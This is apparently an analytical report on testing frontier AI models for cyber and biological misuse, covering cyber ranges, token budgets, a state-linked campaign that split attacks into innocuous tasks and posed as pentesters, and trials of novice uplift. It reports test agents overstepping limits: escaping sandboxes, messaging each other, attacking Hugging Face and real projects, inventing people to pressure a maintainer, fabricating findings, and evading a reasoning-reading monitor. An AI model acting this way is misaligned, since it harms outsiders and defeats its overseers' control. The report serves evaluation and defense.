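Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint completed 22. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate of about 26% to 88%, so results from the first cyber range alone are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. The newer checkpoint also completed "Cooling Tower" three times, which makes the improvement more convincing.

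The difference between the checkpoints is a problem for any red team that tests a model early. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, but the organisations Anthropic gave access to received the much stronger April version. The first published results therefore understated the cyber ability of the model that people outside Anthropic could use.

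The earlier checkpoint failed "Cooling Tower" because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI also learned little about whether it could attack industrial systems.

Open-weight models are some way behind closed models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far in "The Last Ones" as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI couldn't tell whether such models stall because they lack a particular hacking skill or because they can't sustain a long plan. It also didn't try to maximize their performance, so an attacker who improved the scaffold might do somewhat better. A joint assessment by UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed American models.

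Some caution about all these scores is reasonable, because UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It is unclear how much the cheating affected the results on the range.

### Tokens in place of time

The budget of 100 million tokens compensates for the time available to a real intruder, who can keep working for days or weeks. For a model, more working time mostly means more tokens. AISI normally limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models under the same conditions.

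AISI reported that no model completed the attack on the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million tokens would therefore have recorded no completions for any model, including Mythos Preview.

AISI and the security company Irregular measured how larger token budgets affected success on a set of shorter tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from ten million to 50 million tokens.

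Under this pattern, early gains in success rate take far fewer tokens than later ones. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the pattern continued, gaining another 25 percentage points would take another 25-fold increase in tokens, to 1.25 billion. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, because the success rate can't exceed 100% and some tasks may be impossible for a model at any budget.

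An attacker's limited money is a poor reason to keep a test's computing budget small. A full attempt at the range with Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who has up to $30,000, could pay for about 350 attempts. AISI estimated the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. AISI's earlier suggestion that testers could represent a novice partly through a small computing budget therefore seems out of date for cyberattacks, though a novice may still lack the skill to build a good scaffold.

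Some attackers don't pay for AI access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political hacker who ran a campaign for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service, while the keys' owners got the bill.

Even 100 million tokens may be too few. The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint was still improving when it reached that limit, so its three completions are a lower bound on what it could do. AISI also found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a person would need, from millions for an hour of human work to billions for a week. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and many real intrusions take much longer than the 20-hour practice attack.

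### What the practice network lacks

AISI's range is easier than many real targets. Nobody defends the network, it lacks common defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, and can't say whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

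Because the alarms are missing, the budget of 100 million tokens may be too generous for a closely watched network, where a long run, like the repeated attempts in the gpt-oss tests, is much riskier for the attacker. AISI could check this by reporting how many completed runs would have triggered an alarm before the data left the network.

The range also favors the model because its designers put in a chain of weaknesses that leads to the database, and this would be true even with defenders. A real network may have no such route, or only one that depends on an employee making a mistake.

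UK AISI plans to add monitoring and active defences to its ranges. It has also tried models on a test copy of its own research platform, which is closer to a working network. Over two weeks in 2026, staff used several models to look for faulty settings in the copy, and found and fixed several real problems. That is good evidence that models can find weaknesses nobody planted. But the staff worked alongside the models and were trying to repair the platform, so the exercise did not measure whether a model could break in unnoticed.

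### The campaign that Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and warning affected organisations.

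The attackers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside their own software, which split each attack into small technical jobs that looked like ordinary security work. They also pretended to work for a legitimate security company testing its clients' defences. Jones and colleagues had split harmful tasks between two models in their experiments, but these attackers used many copies of the same model, none of which saw the whole plan.

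Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack, for example to approve moving from exploring a network to breaking into it, or to decide which data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage.

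That percentage describes how much of the activity the model carried out, and probably leaves out most of the work of building the attackers' software. It is also a poor measure of how much each contribution mattered. For example, an attack may depend on a person spending ten minutes to reject a false lead that would have wasted two days.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. AISI's range avoids much of this problem because it scores a model on its actual progress, whatever the model claims.

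### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outsiders can't check most of this account. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the evidence for blaming a Chinese group. Its November report also lists no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records. Anthropic did include them for several groups in its September 2026 report. The day after announcing the campaign, Anthropic corrected a claim about speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. That is still far too fast for a person typing, but it doesn't show how many of the important decisions Claude made.

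Security researcher Dan Tentler told Ars Technica in November 2025 that he did not believe attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could. AISI's results show that later models can carry out long attacks alone, but they don't settle how much Claude did in September 2025.

A month before Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported no evidence that the company's models had given attackers new tactics or offensive abilities. It said attackers continued to "bolt AI onto old playbooks", mainly to work faster.

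The two companies' findings conflict less than they seem to. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, counted 30 recognised attack techniques in the campaign, and dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk each used about as many. The group differed from those accounts in having a scaffold that let the model carry out one stage after another. A company looking only for new techniques could have missed that difference.

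Google's reports also describe attackers' growing use of AI, though they don't support the details of this campaign. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers becoming more productive with AI in the last quarter of 2025. By May 2026, the group was writing of "industrial-scale" use. It had also found an attacker with a tool, which it believed was developed with AI, for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the attacker planned to use the tool widely, but Google's discovery may have prevented this.

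Each company sees mainly what happens on its own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers sometimes used different AI models at different points in their work. Anthropic saw only GTG-1002's use of Claude, so its 80 to 90% figure can't include anything the group did with another company's model.

A capable group likely used Claude to automate a large part of a real espionage campaign. Claims about the exact share and the group's identity rely on Anthropic's own account.

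### How the attackers' help compares with the testers'

| | AISI's range | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human help during the attack | None | A few decisions per target, and checking of results |
| Scaffold | Simple agent with standard hacking tools | Custom software connecting many copies of Claude to mostly standard tools |
| Splitting the task | The model plans the whole attack | The attackers' software gives out small jobs |
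| Way into the network | Provided | The attackers had to find one |
| Choice of target | One practice network | About 30 organisations |
| Safeguards | AISI does not state whether they were on | On, but the attackers deceived the model |
| Consequence of detection | None | Banned accounts and warnings to victims |

The attackers split up the task, built a scaffold and let the model work at length, all forms of help that red teams also receive. There is no sign that they fine-tuned Claude, whose weights only Anthropic holds, or that they had a helpful-only version, but they got much of the same benefit by lying about who they were. A helpful-only model therefore seems fair compensation for a red team simulating an attacker this capable, at least when the real attack would be over before the developer noticed it. GTG-1002 eventually lost its accounts because its sustained activity exposed it.

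The attackers' largest advantage over the model in AISI's test was human help. If a model running alone gets stuck at step 17, the run ends there, even if an experienced hacker could have solved that step in a few minutes. GTG-1002 had people available to recognise a dead end, reject a password the model had invented or choose a more promising route.

It also had many targets. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of breaking into any one organisation, and the outcomes are independent. A group that tries 30 organisations then has about a 96% chance of getting into at least one. Having many targets helps a group that would accept any of several victims, as a spy agency or a criminal gang often would. It helps much less if the group needs a particular secret from one ministry.

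AISI's models started with access to a network that had no defenders, but this doesn't make up for the lack of human help. One model might fail the range because it needed a single piece of advice, while another might pass but would set off alarms in a real company. The range therefore underestimates what a skilled group could do with a model's help and overestimates a model's ability to attack a well-defended company alone.

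### Whether tests of the time anticipated the campaign

Tests of complete, unaided attacks gave little warning that a largely automated campaign was close. In August 2025, every model that OpenAI ran without hints on its own cyber ranges scored zero. Mythos Preview was the first model AISI tested to finish "The Last Ones", about seven months after Anthropic discovered GTG-1002.

Measures of gradual progress did better. Shortly before the campaign became public, Anthropic had argued that AI had reached a turning point in cybersecurity, citing evaluations in which cyber capabilities doubled in six months. But it wrote afterwards that how quickly attackers used those abilities at scale had "stood out". Anthropic could see from the trend that models were improving, but not when a group of hackers would find them good enough.

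AISI also underestimated at first how quickly models were improving. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 and the faster one by almost six. For models released over the past year, AISI also found that the trend was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

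A test closer to the GTG-1002 espionage campaign would let a person intervene a few times in each run. The developer could allow a skilled hacker five interventions of ten minutes each, then compare the results with runs by the model alone and by the hacker alone. That would show whether the two together can do something neither can do separately. The rough plan in OpenAI's cyber tests was similar help, but a plan written beforehand can't correct a mistake the model makes halfway through. The average number of steps completed is also more useful for judging this kind of attacker than how often the model finishes the whole task, because a person may be able to help the model past the step where it usually stops.

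### Who can now run such a campaign

Anthropic's later evidence suggests that GTG-1002's way of working has spread far beyond state attackers. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Between the first and second halves of that year, the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. The ratings are Anthropic's own, and better detection may explain part of the rise. Only 54 of the accounts used Claude to move from machine to machine inside a network, so most attackers were still using it mainly for preparation.

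By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that every type of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, had adopted the approach. One espionage operation targeted about 50 organisations, and two of its operators were undergraduates. Publicly available software now provides much of the scaffold that GTG-1002 had to build. These cases show that developers should use an elaborate scaffold even when testing for attackers without state backing. They aren't evidence of how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chose them for being notable.

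None of these cyber cases involved Mythos-class models. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. In one case, a Russian espionage operation, AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and rebuilt it if they had. AISI's range lacks defences, and adding an alarm that ends the run would make the test more realistic for a careless intruder, but too strict for a group that can learn from being detected and return with new malware.

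## Tests with fewer restrictions that reached real systems

Switching off a model's safeguards and giving it hacking tools or internet access makes a test more like a real attack, but the test can then harm outsiders if the model gets beyond its practice targets. In 2026 this happened in cyber tests run by AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI. All three had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. AISI had left the models' internet connection open on purpose, Anthropic wrongly thought it was closed, and OpenAI had restricted it, but its models broke through the restrictions.

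### AISI's 122 runs with internet access

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, one of them new. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the agents had internet access so they could download tools and so the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do.

In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise, and AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only someone's vigilance prevented it.

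Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run out of 35, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These figures are a poor guide to how often each model would misbehave from a fresh start, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

AISI had put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to protect its own systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. AISI relied on the models' own restraint to protect everyone else. It had not told them what they must not do online, because it was unclear whether models with safety training needed such instructions. Mistakes in some prompts also led agents to conclude that they could not solve the task within its intended scope, but agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too.

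Nobody was watching the runs live. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped every run within an hour. Later that day it disabled access to the models for all its users, according to the legal news service Out-Law. The software developer Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all, and thought real attacks were an unsurprising result. AISI accepts part of this criticism. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

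AISI now requires a justification for internet access in each evaluation. It is also adding live monitoring, finer network controls for its ranges, and checks that the intended solution works.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 runs of its own cyber evaluations in which Claude could have got online. Anthropic reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs.

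The models were attempting capture-the-flag challenges in environments built by Irregular, the security company that had worked with AISI on token budgets. They ran without the filters and monitoring of a released model but kept their safety training, so they were not helpful-only versions. Anthropic assumed that the environments had no internet connection and told Claude so in its prompts. The connection was in fact open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither had checked it properly. The prompts also did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

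In the most serious of these incidents, Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

At first Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. It revised this view on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. To test this, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record of its attack and added clearer signs that the internet was real.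 The model's behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

The open connection was still the immediate cause. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI had isolated its models more than the other two organisations had. It was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and was responsible for most of the attack.

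Besides switching off the filters, OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning tokens than its customers can use. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. OpenAI provided an internal service with copies of software packages so the agents could install software without contacting public websites.

Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, and also used it to leave messages for each other. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might have solutions to their tasks. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data.

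OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop its agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message system and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the package service. OpenAI took the affected copy offline, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI did not find evidence linking its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made the break-in public.

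METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders therefore depend mainly on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings in May and June.

Two features of the test made the agents more likely to misbehave. First, ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Second, the large token budget gave agents longer to look for a way out, and they were more likely to join in the misbehavior when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

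OpenAI disabled ExploitGym, removed the package service from the test environment, and stopped all training and use of the research model. High-risk tests are no longer allowed to reach the internet directly or through another service, except for a controlled cache of web content that some tests need. These tests also run behind two independent layers of network isolation. Monitoring software now reads the models' written reasoning and alerts staff. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

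OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be right, but staff had already received alerts in June and July and let the tests continue or resume, so the rule about pausing is probably at least as important as the extra monitoring.

### How testing changed afterwards

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review. It soon restarted the internal ones, but outside evaluations of unreleased models stayed paused for several weeks. On 31 August it announced that the outside evaluations had resumed with new safeguards, Reuters reported. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some riskier training environments and that a few were still closed at that point.

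The halt did not prevent the incident at AISI, which was testing Mythos 5 two days later. Anthropic describes the pause on outside testing as covering only unreleased models, and it had already given selected organisations access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new rules, which Anthropic also follows. Most of the rules address something that had gone wrong, and some make a test less realistic.

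| Rule | Problem it addresses | Possible cost to realism |
|---|---|---|
| No internet access by default | Agents could reach outsiders | No online tools, information or people |
| Check the sandbox before each evaluation, and have the model try to escape under supervision | Nobody had noticed the open connection | None, but it takes time |
| Confirm that the task is solvable | Agents looked for other routes when they were stuck | Small, though real targets may be impossible to break into |
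| State which targets and actions are allowed | Agents had no explicit limits | Rules out methods a criminal would use |
| Monitor runs live and end any that break the rules | Agents kept going for hours or days | The rest of the run is lost |

Anthropic also wants testers to tell a model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no internet access. A model wrongly told that it has no access has a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if the network is misconfigured.

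### Less access or better isolation

Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have blocked all three of the incidents it had disclosed in July. But the filters triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Leaving them on would have ended the tests too early for Anthropic to learn anything about the models' abilities.

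Removing fewer restrictions might reduce the risk to real systems. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its commercial products made models over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. Before relying on this, testers would have to check that the instructions don't also lower a model's score on the permitted tasks.

The other reading is that the access was reasonable and the isolation was poor. This fits Anthropic's incidents well, because closing the connection would have protected the outsiders even with every filter off. OpenAI's case is harder to explain this way, because it had isolated its models, and a sandbox for a new model has to withstand hacking abilities that nobody has measured yet. The agents got out through the package service, which was a sensible compromise because it gave them the tools they needed without open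 internet access.

The evidence supports continuing to remove filters but restricting internet access much more strictly. Removing filters changes what a model will attempt, but testers can do it safely if the isolation holds. With an open connection, the model can harm outsiders, whose safety then depends on live monitoring and the model's restraint.

That restraint is unreliable. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari describes a joint review that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. AISI found that Mythos 5 continued its attack even when told that its target was a real person unconnected to the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. A tester doesn't know in advance which of these models a new one will resemble.

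A helpful-only model could be riskier still. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real. In replays, the model usually carried on, which suggests that it stopped by luck. Helpful-only training might remove any chance of a model stopping in this way.

### What isolation takes out of a test

Real attackers use the internet to look things up, find leaked passwords and deceive people. A model on a sealed network can't, so it may fail for lack of something an attacker could find in minutes. How much this matters depends on the model. Web browsing hardly helped gpt-oss with hacking challenges, but that model rarely tried it. The agents in AISI's test used the internet extensively. They tried to manipulate real people, which AISI had never seen before and would not have seen on a sealed range with no people in it.

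Internet access can also make a test less accurate. OpenAI's agents went online to look for solutions, and a model that finds one gets credit for a flaw it did not know how to exploit. A criminal attacking a real company has no such solutions to find, so isolating this kind of test makes the score a better measure of the model's ability.

Testers can replace the internet with a simulation. Anthropic built one in which another model played the websites and people, and set hacking tasks that could be solved only by breaking the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. But in every harmful run, the model's written reasoning correctly treated the situation as at least partly fake, so the simulation can't show whether the newer models would avoid harming real people. It may also exaggerate a model's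 willingness to attack and fail to show what the model could do with the real internet.

Explicit limits and live monitoring affect the results too. Suppose a model reaches its goal in 30 of 100 runs, and the monitor ends another 20 because the model tried something forbidden. Without the monitor, the model's success rate could have been from 30% to 50%. A tester who reports only the 30% could underestimate an attacker who ignores the rules, so the report should list the interrupted runs separately and describe how far each one got.

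For evaluations that need the real internet, Anthropic now works with the outside tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. One of Anthropic's own monitors, which reviews records after a run, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the real systems as simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%. The newer monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

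## Laboratory trials in which novices used AI models

Extra help for testers can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in an attacker's hands, as Schuett and colleagues warned in their comment on NIST's draft. A biologist may get an excellent protocol from a helpful-only model, but a novice using the same model may still ruin the experiment. In an uplift trial, researchers give a model to some volunteers but not to others, set both groups the same task, and compare the results.

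### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience of the main techniques worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group anyone was in.

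The tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing particles of a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

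The novices had some help that a real novice attacker might lack. The laboratory was fully equipped, the models ran without safety classifiers, and everyone got four hours of training in using AI models before being randomly assigned to a group. But participants could not study the tasks at home or ask anyone for advice, even on a public forum.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five with the internet only (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the model group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet-only group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also tended to get further before giving up or running out of time. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four tasks, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

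Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all the tasks, an analysis they added after the trial. They estimated that access to models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore have somewhat lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it, although the researchers put the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

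### What a trial of this size could detect

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks were much harder than expected, so the trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect.

If models had doubled the odds of finishing, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the increase. If they had tripled the odds, the rate would have risen to about 17%, and the chance of detecting that would have been 73%. The result is therefore weak evidence against a doubling and better evidence against anything much larger. Active Site ran the trial, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, likewise expresses some confidence that there was no large effect.

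A task can also be too easy. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot with eight people and fairly basic protocols. The pilot showed no uplift, but even the internet-only group did surprisingly well, so a model had little room to help.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a protein, a task of about three days. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference, an advantage at least that large would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. The paper gives the internet-only group's total after a second attempt as three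 successes, but its account of the attempts adds up to two.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that few or no people without a model can complete. Hong's trial shows the risk in that advice, because if nearly everyone with a model fails too, researchers learn little from the completion rate. Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest dividing the work into segments that participants can attempt even after failing the previous one. This handles the problem better because every participant provides data on every segment.

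### From a good answer to a finished experiment

Models help novices much more with tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with models scored higher than experts who had only the internet.

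This gain is about 3.4 times when measured as a ratio of accuracies. The paper's figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, so 3.4 is the fairer one to compare with Hong's 1.42, though the gap is still large. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) takes the two studies as a sign that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The studies had different participants and tasks, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap comes from the laboratory itself.

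A novice has to do things that a written test leaves out, such as asking questions that bring out the right answer and recognising wrong answers. Experts usually write benchmark questions, using technical terms that a beginner might not know. In Hong's trial, models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants with models requested their materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

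The novice then has to do the physical work, such as keeping cells free of contamination and judging by eye whether they are healthy. Both groups in Hong's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. In early tests at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT with audio and video often told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. When an experiment fails, the novice has to work out which step went wrong, and may have to wait days to find out whether the correction worked.

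Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* similarly argues that developers' tests, including written ones like those OpenAI used for gpt-oss, miss important physical obstacles. It concludes that trials with people doing physical work are probably needed. Epoch AI still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards as a precaution, since existing tests had not shown the risk to be implausible.

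### Trials of attack planning

Some developers have tested whether models help people draft plans for an attack. In Anthropic's trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had internet access, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had eight to ten people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which lists no such trials for six other developers.

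People with Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as the internet-only group, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 about 1.7 times as high. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* lists only the Opus 4 result as statistically significant. It also lists two results for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2.1 times in one trial and 1.5 times in another. Differences of this size between models may therefore partly reflect who took part and how the graders scored the plans.

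Earlier planning trials found smaller gains. In 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reported only mild improvements in accuracy and completeness from GPT-4. Better models probably explain at least part of the increase since then, but Anthropic itself calls text-based trials imperfect proxies for a real attack.

Amazon ran a much larger planning trial on an unreleased model, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 527 non-experts were recruited to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used the model from the start, a second used only the internet, and a third began with the internet and revised its plans with the model on another day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which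 ones involved the model.

Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. After Amazon retrained the model and updated its filters, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a follow-up test.

In each of the four fields, however, the graders judged that at least 19% of the model-assisted work they assessed contained expert-level instruction, and in chemistry 69% did. A red team that looked only at the quality of the model's advice would have reported a serious problem in every field, including three where the advice did not materially improve people's plans.

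### Why the comparison group matters

The framework in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* asks researchers to test people without the model, the model alone, and people with the model. It then defines harmful capability uplift as a ratio:

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

A U of 1 means the model made no difference. Hong's result for growing cells shows why the denominator, the success rate without a model, is necessary. With an AI model, 69% of novices succeeded, but 55% succeeded without one, so U is only about 1.25. A red-team report that gave only the 69% figure would sound alarming.

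Testing the model alone shows whether people are getting all they could from it. The framework's second ratio, S, divides the performance of people using the model by that of the people alone or the model alone, whichever is better. On Zhang and Knight's test about human pathogens, novices scored 0.10 without models and 0.41 with them, and the models alone also averaged 0.41, so U is about 4 and S about 1. On a molecular biology test, assisted novices scored 0.25 and the best model alone scored 0.49, so S is about 0.5. A developer who reported only the model's own score would have overstated what these novices could achieve with it by a factor of nearly two.

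If nobody succeeds without the model but somebody does with it, U is infinite, which the framework treats as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. In a small trial, this could easily be a false alarm. At the 6.6% success rate of Hong's internet-only group, a comparison group of ten would have no successes about half the time.

Under the framework, trials should also be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, for example a fivefold uplift. Hong's result is reassuring by that standard, because the interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which excludes a fivefold uplift. But the trial could easily have missed a twofold uplift, which could matter a great deal if many people were trying to cause harm.

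The choice of comparison group also determines what a trial can show. Amazon's third group got four more hours to work on its plans along with the model, and no group revised its plans without a model, so any improvement could have come from the extra time. Requiring an improvement in new plans as well guards against crediting the model with the effect of extra time, but it could also exclude a model that is useful only for revision, which might be all an attacker needs.

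In a small trial for the AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus using either Beam or the open-weight model Kimi K3. This is a reasonable way to judge Beam's marginal risk. But Reflection concluded from the trial that neither model gives novices material uplift. A comparison between two models cannot establish that by itself, because it doesn't show whether either model is much better than the internet.

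### Volunteers in place of attackers

The trials used quite different people as novices and gave them different kinds of help.

| Trial | Participants | Help provided |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Mostly undergraduates, half of them from biological fields | Equipped laboratory, training in using models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ten people without a science background, 47 with one | A choice of several models |
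| Romero-Severson and colleagues | National laboratory employees with no laboratory experience | Equipped laboratory, advice from an expert when stuck |
| Gupta and colleagues | Mostly people with some coursework in the field but no degree in it | A ready-made scenario, a sample plan and a facilitator |

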